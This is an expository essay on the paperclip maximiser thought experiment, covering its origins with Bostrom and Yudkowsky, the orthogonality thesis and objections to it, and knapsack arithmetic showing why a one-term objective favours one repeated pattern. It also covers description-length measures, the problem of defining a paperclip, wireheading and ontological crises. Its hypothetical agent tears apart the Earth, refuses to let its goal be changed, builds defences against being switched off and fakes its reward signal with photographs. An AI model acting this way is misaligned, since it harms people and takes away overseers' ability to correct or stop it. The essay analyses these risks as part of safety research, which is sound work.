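# The paperclip maximiser: how a one-term objective leads to a uniform world

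## Where the paperclip example comes from and what it assumes

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence, far more capable than any person, whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Writers on AI safety have used it since 2003 to argue that great intelligence does not by itself bring decent goals, and that a harmless-sounding goal becomes dangerous when something very capable pursues it without limit. In the best-known version, the AI starts with ordinary manufacturing, acquires more and more material and machinery, and ends by taking apart the Earth and everyone on it, because their matter could be made into paperclips. The people who introduced the example meant it as an illustration and do not expect an AI to do this with literal paperclips.

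### Goals, utility functions and maximising

The example uses a few terms from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. An agent is anything that selects actions in view of their results, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible world a number, higher for worlds the agent prefers. Someone hunting for a flat might use a similar rule, scoring each flat on rent, light and distance from work and adding up the scores. A dark flat can still get the highest total if its rent is low enough. The paperclip maximiser has a one-term objective, which means its utility function counts only paperclips. A world with a million paperclips and no people therefore scores higher than a world with 999,999 paperclips and eight billion people.

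To maximise is to take whichever available action leads to the highest number. Since results are uncertain, the agent weights each possible result by its probability. Suppose it can have a machine that will certainly make 100 paperclips, or one with an even chance of making 300 or none. It chooses the second, which makes 150 on average. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines the agent this way in a short reference entry, *Paperclip maximizer*. Of two actions it has evaluated, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. His stricter version also counts how long each paperclip lasts. The agent can be wrong about the future and still fit the definition. An office manager who runs out of paperclips buys a box and returns to other work, but the maximiser has no other goal and no number of paperclips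 is enough for it.

A terminal goal is something wanted for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is wanted only because it helps to reach something else. Suppose a woman saves money to buy a train ticket to visit her sister. The money and the ticket are instrumental goals, and her sister's company is a terminal goal. If the sister moves in next door, the woman no longer needs the ticket but still wants the company. For the paperclip maximiser, paperclips are the terminal goal, and steel, electricity, scientific knowledge and its own continued operation are all instrumental. "Want" here describes a pattern in what the system does, without implying that it has feelings. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung understands goals in AI in roughly the same way.

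### Bostrom's paper and Yudkowsky's message

The usual citation for the paperclip example is a short 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The paper is about superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Listing how superintelligence would differ from other technologies, Bostrom writes that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. One might aim only to serve humanity, with no wish to revolt, while another might have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that goal. Paperclips appear again in the discussion of risks, where a "well-meaning team of programmers" makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting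 superintelligence transforms first the Earth and then "increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities".

The example ends there, and in the next sentence Bostrom moves on to what he considers a subtler danger, a "false utopia" that looks desirable now but has lost things essential to human flourishing. Despite these dangers, he concludes that people would run the least overall risk by building superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible.

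Bostrom's sentence describes facilities, not a finished mass of paperclips. A planet covered in mines, furnaces, power plants and computers would still be varied, and Bostrom does not describe what the agent would do when it had nothing left to convert. Later writers tend to describe the end state instead. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which calls the paperclip maximiser a "stock example", mentions the conversion of all matter in the solar system into paperclips. In the retelling in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the AI turns the whole Earth into paperclips, including the humans who instructed it. The goal may well imply this outcome, but Bostrom's sentence does not establish it without a further argument.

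It is uncertain whether Bostrom invented the example. On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote to Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical future technology, about hostile AIs that would have no humanlike qualities except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He used the phrase without introducing it. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August, and it was on his website by 5 August. Yudkowsky's is the earliest confirmed public mention, by more than four months, but academics usually submit conference papers well ahead, so Bostrom may have written his before March. The two knew each other's work. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky twice, though not for the paperclips.

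Yudkowsky believes that he wrote an earlier and fuller message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody has publicly produced it. The dates do not settle who came up with the idea. When the podcaster Sam Harris asked him who did, in a conversation MIRI transcribed as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), Yudkowsky answered "As far as I know, it's me", then added that it could still be Bostrom.

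### A badly chosen goal, or a goal nobody chose

People interpret the lesson of the paperclip story in two ways. In the familiar reading, the designers give the AI a bad goal. A company tells its AI to make paperclips, or programmers write an objective that leaves out nearly everything they care about, and the AI pursues exactly that. AI researchers call this outer misalignment, meaning that the goal the designers specify differs from what they want. Bostrom's description of a mistake "in designing its goal system" fits this reading well.

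Inner misalignment is a different failure, in which training leaves the AI with a goal nobody chose, even though the designers may have specified a good one. Parents who reward a child for good marks face a mild form of this problem. They hope the child will come to love learning, but the child may instead come to love praise or get good at cheating, and the school reports can look the same for years.

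Yudkowsky says that his original point was about inner misalignment. He told Harris that he was answering someone who felt that people should not stand in the way of minds smarter than their own, since such minds would surely create something worthwhile. He worried that a powerful AI would end up with a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. People later retold this as a story about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. Yudkowsky objects that the first general AI will come from a research lab trying to build one, and that the people there "are not dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips. He says they will try to give it a better goal and may fail because doing so is technically hard.

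He later called the tiny shapes squiggles. A wiki entry by Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, now uses the new name and has a historical note on the two lessons. Some readers objected that the paperclip maximiser had by then become a separate idea with its own lesson. They have a point, since nothing in the quoted line from March 2003 indicates how the AI got its goal. The claim that the inner reading was the original one therefore depends on what Yudkowsky said many years later.

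The remedy depends on the reading. More careful wording helps against outer misalignment, but does nothing if training fails to install the goal that the words describe. The agent would act the same way under either reading once it existed, because the world that best satisfies a one-term objective is the same however the agent acquired that objective. Whether training would produce such an agent is a separate, empirical question.

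Under both readings, the paperclips are a stand-in. Yudkowsky describes them as "something that is worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective", meaning that even someone very open to strange forms of value would see none in them. Multicore and colleagues say paperclips were chosen because anyone was unlikely to build such an AI and because, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, paperclips stir no feelings. Yudkowsky does take seriously the possibility that an AI would produce tiny, worthless patterns. When pressed for a figure in an online discussion, he guessed that perhaps one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on them, and admitted that he had never considered the question before that day.

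### The orthogonality thesis

The story assumes that an agent can combine very high intelligence with a worthless goal. Bostrom named this claim the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pictures intelligence and terminal goals (which he calls "final" goals) as perpendicular axes of a graph, where almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which doesn't include wisdom or good judgement about what to aim for.

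Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also warns that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal could be very hard in practice. But he thinks a simple goal, such as maximising paperclips or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, would be easier to build in than humanlike values.

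Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* sets out the best-known argument for the thesis. Suppose a rich alien credibly offers humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would keep growing food, since starving people make no paperclips, and they would fund research into better methods. Their planning would require answering two factual questions: how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and which policy would produce a large number. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same questions and act on the answers without being paid. The questions would be no harder for this agent than for the paid humans, so Yudkowsky concludes that it could be at least as good at making paperclips as they are.

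Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis, which holds only that such an agent exists somewhere among all possible designs, from a strong form, which adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind in some way. The alien example makes the weak form very plausible, but the strong form also assumes that swapping the motive leaves the reasoning intact. Yudkowsky says this would fail if an agent could want paperclips for their own sake only by having some defect that both kept it from noticing how pointless they are and made it less intelligent. The main objection to the thesis challenges much the same assumption.

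### The objection that it would know better

One objection to the paperclip example is that a superintelligent machine would see that paperclips are worthless. The philosophers Müller and Cannon make this objection precise in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). The usual argument that AI threatens human survival has two premises: that superintelligent AI would escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise requires general intelligence, while the second holds only for instrumental intelligence, the narrower skill of finding means to given ends. If so, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses and is invalid. Humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, and a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and calls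 paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic", because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values.

Dung replies that being able to reconsider a goal is different from having a motive to change it. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world, give the right answer whenever someone asked what it ought to do, and still not act on any of it. This reply draws on Bostrom's 2003 argument that an agent judges its options, including altering itself, by the goals it has at the time. If the maximiser expects to make a trillion paperclips by staying as it is, and a few billion by rewriting itself to care about human welfare, it stays as it is, because it compares the two futures by counting paperclips. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he foresees the murders and does not want them now.

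People do revise their deepest aims. Bostrom's answer is that humans have many competing drives and may have no top goal to protect, so his argument applies only to an agent with a definite and clearly identified one. The argument therefore explains why a paperclip maximiser would remain one, but not why an AI would have such a goal in the first place. In 2012 Bostrom also listed cases in which even an agent with a definite goal might change it, for instance to win the trust of partners who can inspect its goals.

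A second objection comes from moral philosophy. If there are objective moral truths, as moral realists hold, a superintelligence would presumably learn them. If moral internalism is also true, sincerely judging that one ought to do something necessarily brings some motivation to do it, so the superintelligence would be moved to act well. Both views have substantial support. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, which Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. But Dung argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine agreed that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strict internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

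These replies work against the claim that a superintelligence must be good, but they are weaker against a more modest suggestion from the philosopher Peter Railton, which Dung also discusses. Railton thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so that highly intelligent AI systems would usually have picked up some moral sensitivity as they developed. That could be true even if a paperclip maximiser is possible. Dung's counter-evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Game-playing programs have become superhuman at collecting rewards that correspond to nothing worthwhile, in some cases by moving in circles indefinitely. Dung leaves open whether the much broader abilities of a superintelligence could also come from training on an arbitrary reward.

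## Why the best arrangement is one pattern repeated

Bostrom's 2003 description left open what the agent would finally make from all the matter it controlled. Under a one-term objective, some arrangement of matter yields the most score per gram, and the agent does best by making that arrangement over and over. This follows from simple arithmetic, but only for objectives of a certain form, so the exact definition of the objective matters.

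### What the agent adds up

In Yudkowsky's stricter definition, the agent's utility is "linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds" that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The unit of utility is therefore the paperclip-second, and one clip that lasts an hour counts as much as 3,600 clips that last one second each. Because utility is linear, each additional paperclip-second adds the same amount, however many there have already been.

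Because the objective counts paperclip-seconds, how long a clip lasts affects which design is best. Suppose a plain steel clip rusts away in 50 years and a coated one lasts 5,000. The coated clip scores a hundred times as much, so it is the better choice if making it takes less than a hundred times the resources. The agent compares all designs by a single number, paperclip-seconds per unit of resource.

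### The bound on the total score

Take a fixed budget of R grams of matter and a list of patterns that the agent could build from it. A pattern here is a small arrangement complete with whatever it needs, such as a clip and its coating. Pattern i costs cᵢ grams and scores vᵢ, so it earns vᵢ/cᵢ points per gram. Let r be the highest of these ratios. No gram can earn more than r points, so R grams cannot earn more than rR. In symbols, if the agent makes xᵢ copies of pattern i, then

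v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … ≤ r(c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …) ≤ rR.

The first step holds because vᵢ is at most r times cᵢ for every pattern, and the second because the agent cannot exceed its budget.

The agent can almost reach this limit by making only the pattern with the best ratio. It makes as many whole copies as its matter allows and has less than one copy's worth left over, so its score falls short of rR by less than the score of one copy. If it used the Earth, which has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, and the best pattern weighed one gram, less than a gram would be left over.

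If two patterns tie for the best ratio, any mixture of them scores equally well. For example, if red and blue clips took exactly the same resources to make, the agent would have no reason to prefer a world of one colour. The world is guaranteed to be uniform only when one pattern is strictly better than the rest.

Real budgets also involve several scarce resources. Suppose a light clip takes 1 gram of matter and 3 units of energy, while a heavy one takes 3 grams and 1 unit. With 400 grams and 400 units of energy, the agent could make 133 clips of either kind alone, but it gets 200 by making 100 of each. Apart from leftovers, an agent never needs more kinds of pattern than it has scarce resources. The result still repeats, because a light clip and a heavy clip together can count as one larger pattern.

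### The knapsack problem

Mathematicians call this task the unbounded knapsack problem. *An empirical analysis of exact algorithms for the unbounded knapsack problem* (Becker and Buriol, 2019) compares methods for solving it. Someone has a knapsack with a weight limit and a list of items, each with a weight and a profit, and must decide how many copies of each to pack for the greatest total profit. The item with the most profit per unit of weight is the "best item". "Unbounded" means that every item is in unlimited supply, which is what allows the same item to be packed again and again. A burglar in a house finds only one of each object, so he takes the jewellery first, then the silver, then the camera, and leaves with a mixed bag. An agent that can turn any matter into more of its best item never has to switch to the next best.

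Hu, Shing and Landa (2004) note in *One Dimensional Knapsack* that if items can be divided, it is best to fill the whole knapsack with the item that has the most value per unit of weight. Whole items may not fit the space exactly. In one of their examples, the items weigh 10, 12 and 7 and are worth 10, 11 and 5, and there is also a worthless filler of weight 1. The item of weight 10 has the best ratio, but in a knapsack of capacity 34, three of them are worth only 30 and leave 4 units of space. One 10 and two 12s fill the knapsack exactly and are worth 32. When the capacity rises to 44 and then to 54, the best packing keeps the two 12s and adds another 10 each time.

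Gilmore and Gomory published this regularity in 1966 in *The Theory and Computation of Knapsack Functions*. Beyond a certain capacity, making room for one more best item changes the best packing only by adding that item. Iwamura (1974) credited them with the discovery but found their proof hard to follow and supplied another. Mathematicians call a related family of results turnpike theorems. Those in *New Turnpike Theorems for the Unbounded Knapsack Problem* (2008) specify when an optimal packing should contain at least one best item. The name fits because a large optimal packing consists mostly of best items, just as a long drive is mostly on the motorway even if it begins and ends on side streets.

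Only a limited weight needs to go to items other than the best one. Suppose all weights are whole numbers and the best item weighs 10. We can add the other items in the packing one at a time, keeping a running total of their weight that starts from zero. Ten or more items give at least eleven totals, so two of the totals must end in the same digit. The items added between those two totals weigh a multiple of 10 altogether, so copies of the best item with the same total weight can replace them without reducing the profit. Repeating this leaves at most nine other items. In the example above, the heaviest item weighs 12, so they weigh at most 108 units, however large the knapsack.

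*More on Change-Making and Related Problems* (2021) gives a general version of this limit. The best item can fill all of the capacity except a part smaller than u², where u is the weight of the heaviest item on the list. The part left for other items is often much smaller than that. Hu and colleagues' calculations imply that, in their example, other items never take up more than 36 units. A knapsack of capacity 1,000,006 would hold 99,997 of the 10s and three of the 12s.

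The u² limit is a very small fraction of the Earth's mass. If the heaviest pattern under consideration weighed a tonne, or 10⁶ grams, less than 10¹² grams would need to go to anything but the best pattern. That is less than one part in a million billion of the planet.

### Close competitors and tiny copies

The agent puts almost no material into a pattern that scores even slightly below the best one. Suppose paperclips earn 1 point per gram and small statues earn 0.99. A tonne of paperclips scores 1,000,000 points, a tonne of statues 990,000, and half a tonne of each 995,000. Using a gram for statues instead of paperclips loses 0.01 points no matter how many paperclips already exist, so the agent makes no statues. A person who liked paperclips 1% more than statues would probably own some of both.

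Gilmore and Gomory's condition, as Hu and colleagues state it, gives a budget large enough to guarantee the regular pattern. This budget is the best item's ratio times its weight, divided by the gap between the two best ratios. For one-gram clips the result is 1 × 1 / 0.01, or 100 grams, and from there on each additional gram becomes another clip. If statues earned 0.9999 points per gram instead, the figure would be 10 kilograms, but each gram beyond that would still become a clip. Statues could appear only in the remainder. If the budget ended in an odd half gram, for example, a single 1.5-gram statue might be made in place of a clip, using the half gram that clips alone would waste.

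By the same arithmetic, the agent can raise its score by making the clips smaller. If it finds a way to make a 0.1-gram object that still counts as a paperclip and lasts as long as the old one-gram version, a kilogram of steel yields 10,000 clips instead of 1,000, and the score rises tenfold. Halving the mass after that would double the score. The shrinking stops only when a smaller object would no longer meet the definition of a paperclip, would take more resources to make than it saved, or would lose too much of its lifetime. For example, a clip with a tenth of the mass that lasted a tenth as long would bring no gain.

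Yudkowsky expected any worthless patterns an AI produced to be tiny, because many objectives award a point for each thing of some kind. An AI with any such objective gets the most points by making each thing as small as it can be while still earning a point. He compared this to people buying cookies that cost a dollar, because they would get far fewer if they spent a hundred thousand dollars on each one.

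He also said that his wider argument does not need the patterns to be small. They could be giant mechanical clocks, or pieces of nickel the size of a solar system, and they would still be worthless. This is consistent with the derivation above, in which repetition follows from the fixed rate of score per unit of resource, whatever the pattern's size. Small patterns are best when the objective counts separate objects. If it instead gave points for each gram of nickel in one solid piece, and more points per gram for larger pieces, the best pattern would be as large as the agent could make it.

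### What the derivation needs

The derivation relies on four conditions. The total score must be the sum of the scores of separate regions, the same scoring rule must apply everywhere, returns must never diminish, and nothing else may raise or lower the score. Many goals fail at least one of these conditions.

For one repeated pattern to be best, the objective has to be the same everywhere. If it counted red clips in the northern hemisphere and blue ones in the southern, the best Earth would have a red half and a blue half, each uniform. If it had a separate rule for every square metre, the best arrangement could be as varied as the rules, but the objective would be enormously long. The resources needed to make a clip also have to be the same everywhere. If the durable clip that took the fewest resources to make in deep space differed from the one that took the fewest near a star, the agent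 would make both.

With diminishing returns, the best arrangement is a mixture. If each further clip added slightly less value than the last, a gram of statue would soon be worth more than a gram of clip. This is why people who worry about maximisers often propose caps or tapering rewards.

The best arrangement can still be one pattern repeated when other things earn points. The agent in the example made no statues, even though they earned points at a flat rate, because it compared them with the other patterns and used all its matter for the best one. An extra term changes the outcome only if making more clips cannot outweigh it. For example, if the agent would lose more points by cutting down a particular forest than it could gain by turning the wood and the ground beneath it into clips, it would leave the forest standing and fill the area around it with clips.

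Additivity fails when the value of a thing depends on what is next to it. Sometimes this makes little difference. If a bolt scores only when it has a nut on it, the agent can treat the bolt and nut as one pattern and repeat that. But choosing a bigger pattern does not handle every such case.

Durand, Levin and Shen (2018), in *Complex Tilings*, studied square tiles with coloured edges, where neighbouring tiles must match in colour along their shared edge. They constructed a finite set of tiles that can cover an endless floor without a mismatch, but only in arrangements that never repeat. In every correct covering, a square of n by n tiles takes at least n bits to describe. For a repeating pattern, the description grows only with the logarithm of n, so making the square a thousand times wider adds a few dozen bits at most. Covering the floor without a mismatch is a very simple goal, yet no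 repeating arrangement of these tiles achieves it.

Even so, the result is far from disordered. Durand and colleagues also proved that any set of tiles that can cover the floor can do so in a way that keeps descriptions short: the length of the description of an n by n square grows no faster than n, although the square contains n² tiles. A comparatively short description therefore fixes most of the tiles in a large square. This difficulty does not arise with paperclip-seconds, because a clip scores the same whatever its neighbours are.

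### A simple goal with a varied result

A simple goal can lead to variety without any rule about neighbours. Suppose an agent has 89 square tiles, and a single tile or any group of tiles joined edge to edge counts as a shape. If the goal is to make as many shapes as possible, the agent leaves all the tiles separate and has 89 identical squares. If the goal is to make as many different shapes as possible, it makes each shape once, starting with the smallest. Counting rotations and mirror images as the same shape, there is one shape with one tile, one with two, two with three, five with four and twelve with five. These 21 shapes use all 89 tiles.

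Both goals are simple, and they differ by a single word. The second produces variety because a shape scores nothing if a copy of it already exists elsewhere, so the total score is no longer the sum of what each region would score on its own. The simplicity of a goal therefore does not settle whether its best world is uniform. The argument that an AI with a simple goal would make the world dull also needs the premise that the goal rewards copies.

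### Measuring uniformity by description length

The usual way to make "uniform" precise is to measure the length of the shortest description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, illustrates the idea with two strings of 20 digits. One is 01 repeated ten times, which "ten 01's" describes completely. The other, 10011010010110110010, has no apparent description shorter than itself. Zurek applies the same measure to physical systems, using the length of the shortest program that could reproduce the state of every particle to a chosen accuracy.

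A program that describes 10²⁷ identical clips arranged on a grid needs a description of one clip, the spacing of the grid and the number of clips. Writing down that number takes about 90 bits, because 2⁹⁰ is slightly more than 10²⁷. That is about as much information as eleven letters of ordinary computer text, and doubling the number of clips adds one more bit. A state is homogeneous when a single pattern and an instruction to repeat it describe all of it.

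Description length is a poor measure of complexity at the other extreme, where the arrangement is random. Suppose each clip on the grid points in one of 1,024 directions, chosen at random. Recording one direction takes 10 bits, so the whole arrangement takes about 10²⁸ bits. The human genome has about three billion letters and fits in about six billion bits. By this measure the jumbled grid is vastly more complex than the genome, though it would offer little to study.

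A typical gas has a long description because, as Zurek points out, it needs a separate entry for the coordinates of each particle, whereas a short subroutine can generate the positions of particles on a regular lattice. Bennett concludes in *Complexity in the Universe* that description length is best thought of as a measure of randomness. It is greatest for sequences of coin tosses, which have hardly any organisation. Organisms, minds and cultures lie somewhere between the lattice and the gas, and we cannot identify them by description length alone.

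In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) use the example of cream poured into coffee. At first the two liquids form separate layers, which are easy to describe. At the end they form a uniform mixture, which is also easy to describe if the position of each droplet is left out. In between there are swirls and tendrils, which take much longer to describe. A measure of complexity should therefore be low for both simple and random states. The paper suggests blurring the picture first, so that random detail averages out, and then measuring the description length of what remains. After blurring, the neat clips and the jumbled clips both become an even grey. However, someone has to decide how much to blur, and so which details count as noise.

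### Logical depth

Bennett's own measure, logical depth, is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description, or from one nearly as short. A string of a million zeros is shallow, because a tiny program prints it in a quick loop. A string of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the string and quickly copies it out. A fossil is deep, because it could plausibly have arisen only through a very long evolution. Crystals are ordered across their whole length, but they strike Bennett as not very complex at all.

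Copying an object barely changes its depth. In Bennett's example, someone puts a single bacterium into a flask of sterile nutrient. The flask's organised complexity rises greatly at that moment and very little afterwards, even when billions of descendants fill it. Likewise, 10²⁷ paperclips are scarcely deeper than one. In his later essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett adds that a deep object cannot come quickly from a shallow one, except by an unlikely accident. If this is right, an agent that replaced an ecosystem with a grid of paperclips could quickly destroy depth that no process could quickly rebuild from the grid.

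Depth is harder to work with than description length. Aaronson and colleagues object that there is no clear way to estimate depth in practice, and that short, fast programs can produce patterns that look very complicated. For example, a computer can quickly generate the swirls in the coffee, so they would count as shallow by Bennett's measure, although most people would call them complex.

A uniform world has a short description, but so can a varied one. Bennett imagines a history of the Earth in which a simple deterministic rule generates every chance event. The resulting planet would have forests and animals as intricate as the real ones, yet a very short program could specify all of it, given enough running time. Its logical depth, roughly the time a short program needs to produce it, would be about the same as the real Earth's.

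The collection of 21 shapes also has a short description, "every shape of up to five tiles". Zurek notes that a program that lists every member of a set can be shorter than one that prints a single member. *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) makes the same point about the whole numbers, which a trivial program can generate even though a typical large number takes many digits to specify. A goal of making every possible shape would thus give a world that was varied but still quick to describe, because a short program can list the shapes in order.

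For any simple goal, "the arrangement that scores highest" is a short description of the best world, so long as the resources are also easy to describe and there are no ties. Finding that arrangement might still take an immense search, so the short description of the paperclip world does not by itself show that the world is uniform. Showing that requires the derivation from fixed scores and resource requirements, which does not establish how intricate the best pattern would be. If the agent needed a long search to find the smallest and most durable clip, a single clip could carry the evidence of that search and be deep in Bennett's sense, and the other 10²⁷ clips would add almost no depth.

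## What counts as a paperclip

A paperclip maximiser can compare patterns only if it has a rule for deciding which of them are paperclips, and the English word leaves many cases open. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) asks whether staples and C-clamps count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap in use. People buying paperclips don't need to settle these cases, but a maximiser does, because its search for whatever earns the most points per gram leads it to them.

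### Four objects and four rules

A paperclip could be a steel clip holding two sheets of paper, a molecule bent into the same shape, a steel clip that will never hold anything because no paper is left, or a clip in a computer simulation. The definition of "paperclip" determines which of these objects count, and therefore which world best satisfies the objective.

| Rule inside the agent | Clip in use | Molecule | Clip that never holds paper | Simulated clip | Best world |
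|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any physical object of that shape | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Molecule-sized clips |
| That shape, in a given steel and range of sizes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Steel clips, usually of the smallest permitted size |
| A steel clip that is holding paper | Yes | No | No | No | Steel clips, each on two scraps of paper |
| That shape, physical or simulated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Molecules or simulations, whichever take fewer resources |

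Petersen suggests that the agent would be "considerably less threatening" if a clip had to have a realistic chance of being useful. Whether this is true depends on how the rule defines "useful". If a clip only has to be able to hold paper, a planet of clips with no people on it satisfies the rule. If it has to be holding paper, the agent can put two scraps in each clip. The agent has a reason to keep people only if the rule mentions people who want their papers held together, and it would then keep them in whatever condition yielded the most clips.

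If simulated clips count, the outcome depends on what the program has to do. If it must work out the position of every atom in every clip, the best world for the agent may be full of computers. If it only has to store a description of one clip and the number of copies, adding one bit to that number can double the count, so the agent needs little more than enough memory to store a very large number.

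Physics limits the choice too. The half-joking forum post *but what if we actually want to maximize paperclips* argues that the thinnest clips would soon fall apart, and that a planet's worth of ordinary ones would melt at the core under its own gravity. It concludes that true paperclip maximisers cannot exist. One reader answered that knowing the limits "tells you what maximization looks like", which seems right, since the agent would choose a sturdier clip and space out its heaps. Another pointed out that although "maximise paperclips" could describe many goals, any particular AI already has a specific one. An autopilot, for example, already has a fixed criterion for the best flight path, such as saving fuel or saving time.

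### Counting clips or raising a number

An AI's goal could concern paperclips in the world, the reading of a sensor that detects them, or a number in its own memory. Similarly, a shopkeeper who wanted only a high total on the till could type one in, but a false total is no use to a shopkeeper who wants money. While the AI is weak, all three goals may lead it to make paperclips, because it has no other way to raise the sensor reading or the number in its memory.

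In Petersen's example, an agent that earns reward when its camera shows a big pile of paperclips may learn to point the camera at photographs of paperclips. He thinks rewards based on several senses might be harder to fake, though this helps less if the agent can rewire itself to set the reward directly, which researchers call wireheading. An agent whose goal is to increase the number of paperclips in the world has no reason to do either. It can predict that a photograph adds no clips, and it has reason to keep its sensors accurate so that it does not waste steel.

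Suppose an agent's only goal is to maximise the reading on its own paperclip counter, a 64-bit register that can hold a number up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Once the agent writes in the maximum, making more paperclips can't raise the reading. If it cares only about the reading at that moment, it can stop there and leave everything else alone.

If the agent's utility adds up the register's reading over time, as with paperclip-seconds, the agent also wants the register to last, so it has a reason to guard against people switching it off. Suppose the chance of losing the register in the next century is one in a million, and another ring of defences would halve that chance. The gain is tiny, but the goal contains nothing to weigh against it. The agent therefore builds the defences unless building them would put the register at greater risk, for example by alarming people who had so far ignored it.

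The agent does more damage to its surroundings if it can enlarge the register. Each added bit doubles the largest number that fits, so each gram of memory is worth more to the agent than the one before. The best outcome for the agent is then as much memory as possible, with every bit set to one. That world is as uniform as a world of paperclips and leaves no more room for anything else.

De Blanc (2011) points out one technical advantage of goals about inputs in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The range of signals an agent can receive stays the same however much its picture of the world changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, exploits this by always maximising the values on its reward channel. De Blanc still finds the approach unsatisfactory, because designers care about changes in the environment and the reward is only a proxy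 that the agent may manipulate.

### When the agent's physics changes

An agent that counts paperclips in the world receives only signals from its sensors, so it needs a model of what causes them, which de Blanc calls an ontology. The agent's goal refers to things in this model, and if the agent adopts a better model, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan. In his example, an agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. When it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer fundamental or clearly defined, and its new model may not include them.

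His proposed remedy is a function φ that translates each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into probabilities for several old states. If U is the old utility function, the agent scores a new state by translating it with φ and averaging U over the results. De Blanc chooses φ together with a second function that translates from the old model to the new one. If the agent translates a state from either model into the other, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as if it had made the prediction in the original model. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings.

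De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, de Blanc's program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third. Under the translated goal, the right end is worth 1 and every other position is worth 0, as most people would expect.

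Other goals would translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position, the same φ would assign full value to the new second position and 0.503 to the middle one. A paperclip maximiser might similarly assign half the value of a paperclip to some object that was not in its old model. If that object took a tenth of the resources that a paperclip does, it would yield five times as much value for the same resources, and the agent would fill the world with it instead of paperclips.

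De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the computation becomes unmanageable for large ones. A University of Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that such translations involve many problems of unequal difficulty. One large group concerns granularity, or how finely a model divides up the world. The corridor example belongs to this group and is probably easy.

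People have handled some of these changes without much trouble. Steelmakers went on making steel after the discovery of the atomic nucleus, and physicists found a meaning for temperature in quantum theory. So concepts can be translated into a new theory, at least in familiar cases, but a machine might not choose the translation its designers would have chosen.

### The diamond maximiser

A goal stated in terms of atoms might be easier to pin down than one about paperclips. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to write a program that, given vast computing power, would make about as much diamond as is physically possible. He chose diamond because it seems to have a crisp definition. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and it counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds (bonds of shared electrons) with exactly four other carbon atoms. The score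 is the total time that all carbon atoms spend bonded this way, with each atom's time measured by a clock travelling with it.

Under this definition, one large diamond scores more than the same carbon in small pieces, because atoms on the surface of a crystal have fewer than four carbon neighbours and score nothing.

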